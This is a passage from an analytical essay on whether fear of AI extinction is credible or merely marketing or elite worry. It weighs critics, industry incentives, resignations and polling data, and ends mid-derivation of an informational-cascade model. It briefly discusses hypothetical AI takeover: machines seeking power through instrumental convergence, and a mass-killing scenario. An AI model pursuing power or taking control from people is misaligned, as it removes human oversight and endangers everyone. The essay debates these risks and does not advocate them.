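Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres apply a version of the outside view to intellectual history. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. Transhumanists, including an early branch called Extropians, want to improve the human body and mind with technology. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence, and cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. The other three are Yudkowsky's Rationalists; effective altruists, who try to do the most good by calculation; and longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future.

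In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres argues that these movements shaped the concept of existential risk. Nick Bostrom and others defined it as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which Bostrom estimates could include 10<sup>58</sup> digital people living in computer simulations. Torres does not think it would be a tragedy if those people never existed, and suspects that most readers agree.

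This is a good objection to one way of counting the stakes. It weakens Carlsmith's last premise, but not the worry about losing control to machines. The origins of that worry cannot settle whether we will lose control. Francis Galton, who coined the word eugenics, also developed the idea of correlation. Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, gave statisticians the formula they still use, and it works regardless of what either man believed about breeding.

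Torres treats plain human extinction separately and agrees that everyone should care about it if it is plausible, but objects that nobody has given a believable account of how an AI system would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested microscopic "diamondoid bacteria" that hide in people's blood and kill them all at the same moment. Defenders of such stories may reply that a superintelligence's technology would look like magic to us, but Torres says that if any story is allowed, there is nothing left to discuss. That is a fair criticism of the stories, but it has less force against Carlsmith's takeover premise, which requires people to lose power but doesn't require everyone to die.

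Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, also judges the field largely by its associations, including science fiction, religious longing and money from the technology industry. But he makes one argument that doesn't depend on those associations. He sees no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. The obvious reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power as a means to almost any goal, even if domination was never its ultimate purpose.

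### Whether the warnings are advertisements

There is more evidence to work with on the marketing hypothesis, which is a claim about motives. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, wrote in Zeteo after Jacob Coxon's resignation that the prospect of an AI turning on its makers sounds like the plot of a science fiction film, and that readers should be wary of trusting the industry's account. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published by Noema in December 2025, explains how the warnings might benefit AI companies. In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology appear as humanity's reluctant guardians, and investors stop applying ordinary business measures to a company that may be building the last invention people ever need. An arrival date five to twenty years away is close enough to justify spending now but too distant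 for anyone to have to answer for the prediction. Meanwhile, governments neglect present harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, says of the warnings, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." Politicians responded to the September alarm by calling for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow fast to prepare for selling shares to the public. But he also calls a stated 10 per cent chance of extinction guesswork.

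Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge on their book's website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* They say a chief executive's motives affect how far we should trust the executive but are no evidence of how a smart machine would behave. They also point out that researchers with no company to promote gave the warning first. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Elon Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI was a foolish idea. Lina Khan, then a competition regulator with no AI product to sell, guessed in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was about 15 per cent.

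We can partly test whether the warnings are advertising by looking at who hears them. If they were, executives should make them most loudly to people with money or power over the company. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when he addressed Congress in 2023 he listed risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks but left out that threat. Anthropic filed the documents for its share sale in October 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #192* noted that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Coxon says that executives choose calmer words for the press than they use in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. This evidence fits badly with the advertising explanation, though the last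 item is only Coxon's word.

Kantrowitz's suggestion that the alarm could hurt the share sales held up less well. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest stock market debut ever. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

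O'Sullivan's argument holds up better against the evidence than the crude accusation of lying, because a warning can serve a company even if the person who gives it is sincere. It also proves less, because it establishes who benefits from the fear of superintelligence but not whether the fear is justified.

### Money on both sides

People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sold most of the chips for the AI boom, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work." Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company with a different approach to AI, and he benefits if investors decide that today's language models are a dead end. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates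 who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Most of the early money for AI safety came from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, got most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another large donor. O'Sullivan argues that such money shapes what researchers study and explains why concern about superintelligence has spread so far in government. But Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they stood to gain from the boom their grantees were warning about.

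| Speaker | Reasons to exaggerate the danger | Reasons to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI executives | The product seems powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals | Hearings, pauses and lawsuits cost money |
| Investors and chipmakers | Few, unless they back a company that sells itself as safe | A slowdown would reduce the value of what they own |
| Safety researchers | Their grants and jobs depend on the problem | Blunt warnings may cost them access to the companies |
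| Staff who resign in protest | Fame, book deals and a new career | Any shares they still hold in the industry |
| Critics of the industry | Few, since the fear makes the technology sound impressive | Their audience distrusts the companies, and they want attention for present harms |

Nearly everyone has an interest, so having one is not a reason to ignore a speaker. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. American courts admit some second-hand statements of this kind, reasoning that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. Two senior researchers at AI companies have made statements that are unflattering to their employers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit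 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (reported in Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

### How far a warning should move a reader

Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio, as in the example of fashionable warnings, is known as Bayes' rule, and it works for a speaker's testimony too:

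odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 per cent probability that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. An AI company then issues a warning. She thinks the company was 60 per cent likely to do so if the danger is real and 50 per cent likely if it isn't, because it has commercial reasons to warn either way. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. Her odds rise to 1.2 to 19, which is a probability of about 6 per cent.

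Suppose a researcher gives up a fortune to resign in protest. She thinks he was four times as likely to do this if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her original odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. His resignation changes her estimate much more because fewer people would give up a fortune for show.

The ratio of 4 in that second calculation is right only for a person the reader had picked in advance, but journalists look for whoever resigned. Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, each of whom has a one in a thousand chance of resigning like this even if there is no danger. The chance that nobody does so is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one dramatic resignation is about 99 per cent. Danger could raise that chance only to 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio for "somebody resigned" is therefore about 1.01, and the reader should stay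 at 5 per cent.

The number of resignations is much better evidence. She should expect about five if there is no danger, and about 20 if danger makes each person four times as likely to resign. For *n* resignations, the likelihood ratio is roughly 4<sup>*n*</sup> × e<sup>−15</sup>. Each resignation multiplies the ratio by four, and e<sup>−15</sup> accounts for everyone who stayed. Ten resignations would count against the danger, and eleven would count slightly in favour of it. Only one would be strong evidence of safety. Nobody should take the cut-off literally, because employees influence each other and nobody knows the true rates. But a reader who hears about one resignation should ask how many there were, and out of how many staff.

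### What Coxon gave up, and what he knew

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. He had been there for four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. When the company went public in November, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but Mills notes that they did so after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested.

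His interests were still mixed. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and they could be worth a great deal if the company goes public. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and added, "I like money, bro." The Standard reports that after people mocked him online, he promised to give the proceeds to AI safety organisations. Kantrowitz observes that speaking out can lead to a good career of podcasts, book deals and advocacy jobs, though he says this doesn't invalidate the warnings. But Coxon accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so his warning could have reduced the value of his shares.

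Stanciuc called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he stresses that he never called it fake. He told Mills that he was worried about the future and had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pushing ahead.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon is sincere. It also supports his claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, which he was well placed to know and which Hubinger publicly confirmed. The marketing hypothesis therefore looks weaker for these two men. But sincere people are often wrong, and his sacrifice is almost no evidence of what a superintelligence would do. The trap also applies to his case. Anthropic had about 5,600 staff, so at the invented rate above, five or six of them would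 have resigned like this even in a safe world. A full count of such resignations at each company, with the reasons people gave, would be more useful than his story.

### The letter of July 2026

The number of employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" can be compared with the total staff at their companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers at its launch on 28 July, and by early August Willison, a software developer and blogger, put it at 1,324. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a tally from the first evening that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's, which made 4 per cent of all their staff combined.

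The signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They affirmed "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but did not mention extinction. Soares complained that this was too mild, and that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. It also means that readers can't count the signatures as support for the view that AI may kill everyone.

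Signing also carried little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it himself, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. The companies also had a commercial reason to like the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. A government that could slow all of them at once would remove that problem, and would also protect whichever company was ahead.

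The 96 per cent who didn't sign are equally hard to interpret. Some must have disagreed, but others may never have seen the letter, and the LinkedIn totals presumably include people in sales and accounts. A secret ballot of every technical employee, with one question about extinction and another about the next ten years, would avoid most of these problems. Surveys of researchers outside the companies are closer to such a ballot than the letter is.

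## Find out who worries, by income, education and country

Most of the people who signed the July letter have well-paid jobs in one industry, so their signatures don't show whether anyone else is worried. If Maciej Cegłowski is right that superintelligence is a rich man's worry, the worry should be more common among the rich than among people who struggle to pay the rent. We can check that with opinion polls.

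### An old complaint about environmentalists

In a 1977 *Harper's* essay, the journalist William Tucker made a similar complaint about environmentalism, arguing that people who already lived comfortably were blocking the growth that poorer people still needed. One of his examples was Storm King Mountain, on the Hudson River, where well-off residents were fighting a power company's plan for a hydroelectric plant.

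The sociologists Denton Morrison and Riley Dunlap pointed out in 1986 that "elitist" can mean that the worried people are privileged, that their remedies serve their own interests, or that the costs of those remedies fall on the poor. Any one of these can be true without the others. They concluded that environmental activists were better off than average, like activists for most causes, but that few were upper class. They found little sign that the activists consistently pursued their own interests. The costs of environmental reforms tended to fall more heavily on the poor, but Morrison and Dunlap expected this to change as reformers turned to problems such as toxic waste, which already harmed the poor most.

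Surveys abroad gave less support to Tucker's view. In 1992 Gallup surveyed 24 countries, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and found that people in the poorer ones were about as concerned for the environment as people in the richer ones. In later surveys, people in rich countries were more willing to pay higher prices or taxes to protect it. Wealth apparently had more effect on what people would pay than on whether they worried.

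### Rich and poor Americans

Americans with lower incomes are more pessimistic about AI in general. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), pollsters telephoned 1,562 adults that April and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. Fifty-nine per cent of those with household incomes below $50,000 expected more harm, compared with 30 per cent of those with incomes above $200,000.

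Part of this difference may come from experience with AI. In the richest group, 35 per cent used AI tools very often, compared with 10 per cent in the poorest, and few frequent users expected more harm than good. But people who dislike AI also avoid it, so we can't tell from the poll whether the use or the attitude came first.

The gap is smaller when the question is about concern. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 40 per cent of people in every income group up to $200,000 were "very concerned", compared with 31 per cent of those above it.

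Neither question mentions extinction. YouGov (2026) asked about it directly in an online survey of 1,099 adult citizens at the start of April. Of those surveyed, 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as in YouGov's 2023 findings. The table compares the groups, with all figures in per cent.

| Answer | Pollster | Lowest incomes | Highest incomes | No degree | Degree | Women | Men |
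|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 59 | 30 | 48 | 36 | 51 | 37 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 40 | 31 | 38 | 39 | 44 | 32 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov, April 2026 | 47 | 37 | 48 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 46 | 45 |

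The lowest income group is below $50,000 in every row. The highest is above $200,000 for Quinnipiac but above $100,000 for YouGov, which makes Quinnipiac's gaps look larger. The six-point gap on extinction could easily be chance, because the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about ten points. But poorer people were also more likely to say they were unsure. Without those who were unsure, 60 per cent of the lowest income group and 48 per cent of the highest were concerned, so the richest group was not the most worried on either calculation.

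One result points weakly in the other direction. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 21 per cent of people with incomes above $100,000 included AI, compared with 15 per cent of those below $50,000. This gap could also be due to chance.

Women are gloomier than men about AI in general, and Fox News (2026) found that women without a college degree were among the voters who viewed it least favourably. But men and women hardly differ in their concern about extinction from AI, even though white men tend to worry less than other people about many hazards. Concern about extinction varies more by race. In YouGov's April survey, 14 per cent of white respondents were very concerned about it, compared with 25 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Hispanic respondents.

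Income, education and sex are correlated, so a better test considers them together. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes one that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The researchers recruited 403 people online, described 16 possible harms to them, and averaged each person's concern across all 16. They used a regression, which estimates how much each trait predicts concern while holding the others constant. Income, social class and education did not predict concern. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern, but all the traits together accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in concern between people.

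Superintelligence came 13th among the 16 worries. Spirituality was again the only personal trait noticeably linked to it, with a correlation of 0.20, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation. Because that link is weak and neither education nor religiosity showed one, the result gives little support to the claim that the worry is a religion for clever people.

People in the technology industry do not stand out either. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens whether they were concerned that any technology, not only AI, would end the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the industry, 43 per cent were concerned, compared with 41 per cent of all respondents. Ordinary polls do not reach enough billionaires to show whether they worry more than other people, so that part of the charge remains untested.

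### How much a worried answer means

The share of people who count as worried depends on how strong a claim the poll asks them to accept. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree with that. YouGov's figure of 45 per cent in April came from a starker question, and before the autumn's alarm. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. When YouGov's respondents in 2025 had to choose among causes of extinction, only 16 per cent picked AI,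 which came fifth behind nuclear war at 55 per cent, climate change, a pandemic and a meteor.

It is easy to agree that something is worrying, so it helps to ask which issues people would put first. Only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2 per cent did both. Most of those who named AI presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

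Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Voters may also give it low priority because they expect extinction in two centuries, since the question gave no date, or because they believe that no politician can prevent it. The low priority is a reason to doubt that 27 per cent of voters have thought the matter through, though it doesn't prove that people are insincere.

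Some people answer polls carelessly or as a joke. From YouGov's list of threats, 3 per cent chose a zombie apocalypse and 2 per cent an alien invasion. Scott Alexander calls this noise the Lizardman's Constant, after a 2013 poll in which 4 per cent of Americans said lizard people control society. Noise on this scale cannot explain a figure of 45 per cent, but it matters more when polls measure small groups with extreme views.

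The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned. Of 2,064 adults who answered online, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, with equal shares on the left and right. Another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The 17 per cent figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that about one adult in six holds a much more extreme view than even Evan Hubinger does. The Blaze asked Politico for more detail about the respondents but had no answer by its deadline.

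People who fear for human survival may not have superintelligence in mind either. In September Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore be thinking of a terrorist or a government using powerful AI, which is a different danger from misalignment.

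### Experts, and people in other countries

AI experts report less concern about AI than the American public does, although they should be among the most worried if comfort and education produced the worry. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a comparison that Pew published in 2025, 15 per cent of about a thousand AI experts were more concerned and 47 per cent were more excited.

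The experts may know better, or they may favour AI because they earn their living from it. Knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because 63 per cent of the male experts but only 36 per cent of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The comparison is also about AI in general, and an expert can be excited about AI while thinking there is a real chance it will cause a catastrophe.

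Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in 2025. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. Brazil is much poorer than South Korea, so a country's wealth does not explain the pattern. People in poorer countries had generally heard less about AI, and someone who has never heard of superintelligence cannot worry about it. Their lack of worry reflects limited access to news and the internet, and does not show whether they would find the danger believable.

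Pollsters have rarely asked people in poorer countries about extinction from AI. Gallup's 1992 survey found that people in poorer countries worried about the environment, which is a reason not to assume they would dismiss the risk from AI. But the environment is a poor guide here, because people can see environmental damage such as a dry well but not a superintelligence.

### The people who work on the problem

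The organised field looks much more like the group Cegłowski describes. In surveys of effective altruists, who provide many of the field's staff and much of its money, around seven in ten respondents are men and about three-quarters are white. Most are under 40, and nearly all have a degree or are studying for one. Men are an even larger majority in smaller surveys of AI safety researchers. So Morrison and Dunlap's first charge is largely true of the field, but false of the worried public.

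The 18 per cent who told YouGov they were "very concerned" about extinction represent more than 40 million American adults. The field employs a few thousand people at most. People who learn about the worry from podcasts and bestsellers hear only from those few thousand, and may conclude that nobody else shares it.

Activists and researchers in most fields are more educated than the people they hope to protect. Clair Patterson, who campaigned against leaded petrol from the 1960s, was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, and some of the highest levels of lead were in the blood of poor children in American cities. Nobody would now call his concern a luxury. But a narrow group can still overlook things. Researchers with secure careers may give little thought to how the speed of AI's arrival would affect a call-centre worker in Manila, so Timnit Gebru and others have good reason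 to ask who is missing from the discussion.

### Whether the remedies serve those who propose them

Whether the second charge applies depends on the proposed remedy. In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. His proposal is open to the charge because OpenAI could have afforded the lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new company. A coordinated slowdown is also open to it because it would protect the leading companies.

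A ban on superintelligence would not benefit any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international agreement to stop its development, and The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban it in the United States. Either would end the main project of OpenAI and Anthropic and hurt Anthropic's early backers, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. People who run safety organisations would keep their jobs for a while, but a ban that worked would eventually leave many of them with less to do.

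The remedies are also popular well beyond the industry. In September Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked what the companies should do, 47 per cent said slow down and 30 per cent said stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, the public was not simply taking the companies' word. A Public First poll was closer, with 48 per cent for a pause in AI development and 31 per cent against. This support doesn't show that the remedies are wise, but it makes them hard to describe as the project of an elite.

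### Who would pay, and who would bear a catastrophe

Tucker's strongest argument, about costs, is also the strongest version of the charge that people who want to slow AI down are elitist. The first losses from a slowdown would fall on the owners of AI companies and their suppliers. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the country's shares, so the wealthy would bear most of those losses, though ordinary pension savers would lose some money too.

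The harm from delaying AI's benefits could be spread less fairly. If better AI would soon discover cheap medicines, or give competent medical advice in places with no doctor, a slowdown would hurt sick people in poor countries most, because rich people can already see a specialist. This objection deserves a serious answer from anyone who proposes a long pause.

The strength of this argument depends on what is slowed down. If developers stopped training more powerful systems, clinics could still use and adopt today's. It also depends on whether the benefits would reach the poor, which poorer Americans doubt. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent of the richest group expected AI to do more good than harm in medicine, compared with 48 per cent of the poorest. The poorer group may be wrong, since poor people have gained a great deal from earlier medical advances such as vaccines.

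A slowdown would also bring some relief to people without much money. In YouGov's April survey, 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and slower progress would give workers longer to adapt. The effect on people who live near data centres would be mixed, because a slowdown could spare some households higher electricity bills but deprive others of work. In March, 65 per cent of Quinnipiac University's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and most of those opponents cited electricity costs. Among supporters, 77 per cent cited the jobs it would create.

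Together, these burdens look less unfair to the poor within rich countries than a petrol tax would be. Nobody knows how fair they would be to poor countries, because the benefits those countries would have to wait for are still mostly predictions.

Preventing extinction would benefit everyone, whatever their income. But if an AI system helped someone cause a smaller disaster, such as a pandemic or a power grid shutdown, people with savings, spare rooms and private doctors would have the best chance of getting through it.

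People also differ in how much say they have over the risk. In 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 5 per cent of Americans thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 37 per cent thought they did not and most of the rest didn't know enough to say. Americans can at least vote for politicians who regulate the companies. Someone in Lagos would lose as much as someone in San Francisco in the worst case, but can't vote in American elections and probably owns no shares in the companies.

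## Ask whether the worry spread by evidence, imitation or status

Fear of extinction from AI is common at every income level, but the polls do not show how so many people came to have it. People may have looked at the evidence, copied others, or taken up a worry that suits their place in society. Scholars have studied the last possibility since the 1980s, starting from the fact that there are far more dangers than anyone can attend to.

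### How a society picks its dangers

In *Risk and Culture*, Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) argue that a society picks out the dangers that help it defend its way of life. Douglas, an anthropologist, had lived among the Lele of central Africa, who suffered from leprosy, tuberculosis and fevers but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They tended to blame these on the misconduct of some powerful elder. These dangers were real, and worrying about them also helped the Lele keep their leaders in check.

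Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the same idea to the United States. People in large hierarchies, such as armies, mostly fear disorder and war, while people who live by the market fear economic collapse. A small voluntary group of equals can't offer promotions or salaries, and anyone can leave. A vast danger created by corrupt outsiders gives its members a reason to stay. Douglas and Wildavsky thought this explained much of the sudden American concern about pollution.

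People who worry about superintelligence resemble such a group in some ways. The early ones met on mailing lists and blogs, and they blame large companies for an enormous danger. But many of them admire markets and new technology, and some of the most worried work for the companies they accuse. If the theory were right, people who admire markets should have been among the last to worry about superintelligence.

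Survey researchers have been sceptical of the theory. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, questioned how well it explains differences between people. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) tested it on about a thousand French adults and found that cultural outlook explained at most 6 per cent of the variation in how they rated risks.

Even a better result would not have shown how large each danger is. John Adams (2016), in a chapter also called *Risk and Culture*, defends the theory by arguing that all risk is perceived, because the future exists only in the imagination. People do have to imagine the future to estimate a risk, but their culture doesn't change an asteroid's path. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes a stronger criticism, that the theory leads to denial of climate science. Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022), in *Cultural Theory's contributions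 to climate science*, reply that his evidence does not withstand scrutiny.

### The men who fear least

Status can also lead people to overlook a danger. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) compared how 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans rated hazards. White men rated the risks lower than everyone else did, and much lower than white women did. Being male alone could not explain the difference, because non-white men and women gave similar ratings. According to Science News' *Risky Business*, the researchers found this by chance when they sorted their data by race and sex, and they named it the "white male effect".

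Most of the gap came from about 30 per cent of the white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. These men trusted experts more than other people did, and they disliked giving the public a say in decisions about risk. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reported a new national survey in which white men stood apart again, but the pattern was more complicated. Asian men, for example, viewed some risks much as white men did.

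Flynn and his colleagues suggested that power, status and trust explained the effect. People who run an industry and profit from it may find it easy to believe it is safe. In *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk*, Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) asked whether people see more risk when they feel vulnerable and unfairly treated. Such feelings explain part of the effect, but race and sex still predict people's risk ratings after researchers allow for them. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues offer another explanation. They note that the fearless men tend to be individualists who dislike egalitarian ideas, and argue that people dismiss a danger when admitting it would threaten the activities that give them their standing.

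This makes it harder to call fear of superintelligence a privileged person's worry, since privileged men usually worry less. If the leaders of AI companies followed that pattern, they would play down the danger, as Jensen Huang does. Many of them don't, which is a reason to take them seriously, but only a small one, because they may belong to the 70 per cent of white men who are outside the fearless group.

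### Crawford's apex predator

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 *New York Times* essay, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, observed that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that the biggest threat such men can imagine may be a machine that replaces them as the "apex predator". Other people already had more immediate problems with AI. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and its advertising system had shown women fewer ads for highly paid jobs than men.

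Crawford's argument and the white male effect could both be true. A powerful man might overlook a danger that falls on other people and exaggerate one that threatens his own position. But if status can explain both alarm and calm, neither reaction can test the explanation, so a reader should ask what each version predicts before looking at the evidence. Crawford's version implies that fear of extinction should be strongest among the privileged. The polls do not show this. In April 2026, 43 per cent of white Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 45 per cent of Black and 47 per cent of Hispanic Americans, according to YouGov.

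However, Crawford was writing about who gets heard, and she was largely right about that. The public discussion in 2016 did revolve around Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom. A newspaper that quotes only people like them will give its readers a poor idea of what AI is doing to everyone else. But the harms Crawford listed and the danger these men warned about can both be real.

### Two warnings that people laughed at

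Before the 1990s, astronomers who warned about asteroids complained of the "giggle factor", though they already had good evidence. In 1960 Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues identified a mineral at Meteor Crater in Arizona that forms only under enormous pressure, which showed that something had struck the ground there. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported a layer of iridium, a metal common in asteroids but rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks from the time when the dinosaurs died out. In 1985 a *New York Times* editorial said astronomers should leave the task of looking for the causes of earthly events in the stars to astrologers.

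People eventually stopped laughing at the asteroid threat because of evidence that anyone could understand. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as big as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. It has since done so, and none of those it found will hit the Earth in the next century. The people who laughed were therefore wrong to think the danger didn't deserve study, even though the findings were reassuring.

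The second case concerns the rich technologists whom critics accuse of inventing dangers. On 13 February 2020, the news site Recode reported that the technology industry was terrified of the new coronavirus. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put up a sign asking visitors not to shake hands. American health officials were still calling the immediate risk to the public low, and many people saw the precautions as another eccentricity of the wealthy. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic within a month.

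The investors had noticed that case numbers were doubling every few days in China, and they understood what repeated doubling leads to. Outsiders could not tell from the investors' social position whether this reasoning was sound. The industry also showed no general skill at forecasting. On 6 March Musk called the panic over the virus "dumb", and two weeks later he predicted that the United States would have close to zero new cases by the end of April.

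Both warnings are famous because they turned out to be justified. Many other ridiculed warnings deserved the ridicule, so these two show only that ridicule is weak evidence against a warning. Ridicule can also discourage research. A young astronomer in 1985 who wanted a permanent job had a reason to study something other than impacts, and the resulting shortage of research would have made the danger look more doubtful than it was.

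### How a line of sensible people can all be wrong

Laughter and alarm can both spread through imitation. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even if everyone is reasonable.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide one after another whether to believe it. Each person has a private clue that points the right way with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Each person sees the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

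Ann goes first and follows her clue. If Bob's clue agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob made opposite choices, Carol, who is third, knows that their clues conflicted, which leaves her in the position Ann was in. If they made the same choice, Ann's clue must have pointed that way and Bob's probably did too. Together these outweigh Carol's single clue, so she joins them whatever her clue is. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue, so the fourth person faces the same decision as Carol did and also copies Ann and Bob, as does everyone after that.

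The first pair can do three things:

Both choose correctly: *p* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = *p*(1 + *p*)/2

Both choose wrongly: (1 − *p*) × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/2) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2

They choose differently: *p*(1 − *p*)

In the first line, Ann's clue is right, and Bob either has a right clue or has a wrong one and wins the coin toss. The second line works in the same way with right and wrong exchanged. If the two choose differently, the next pair starts afresh, so the crowd's final belief depends only on the relative size of the first two probabilities. The chance that it ends up wrong is the second divided by the sum of both:

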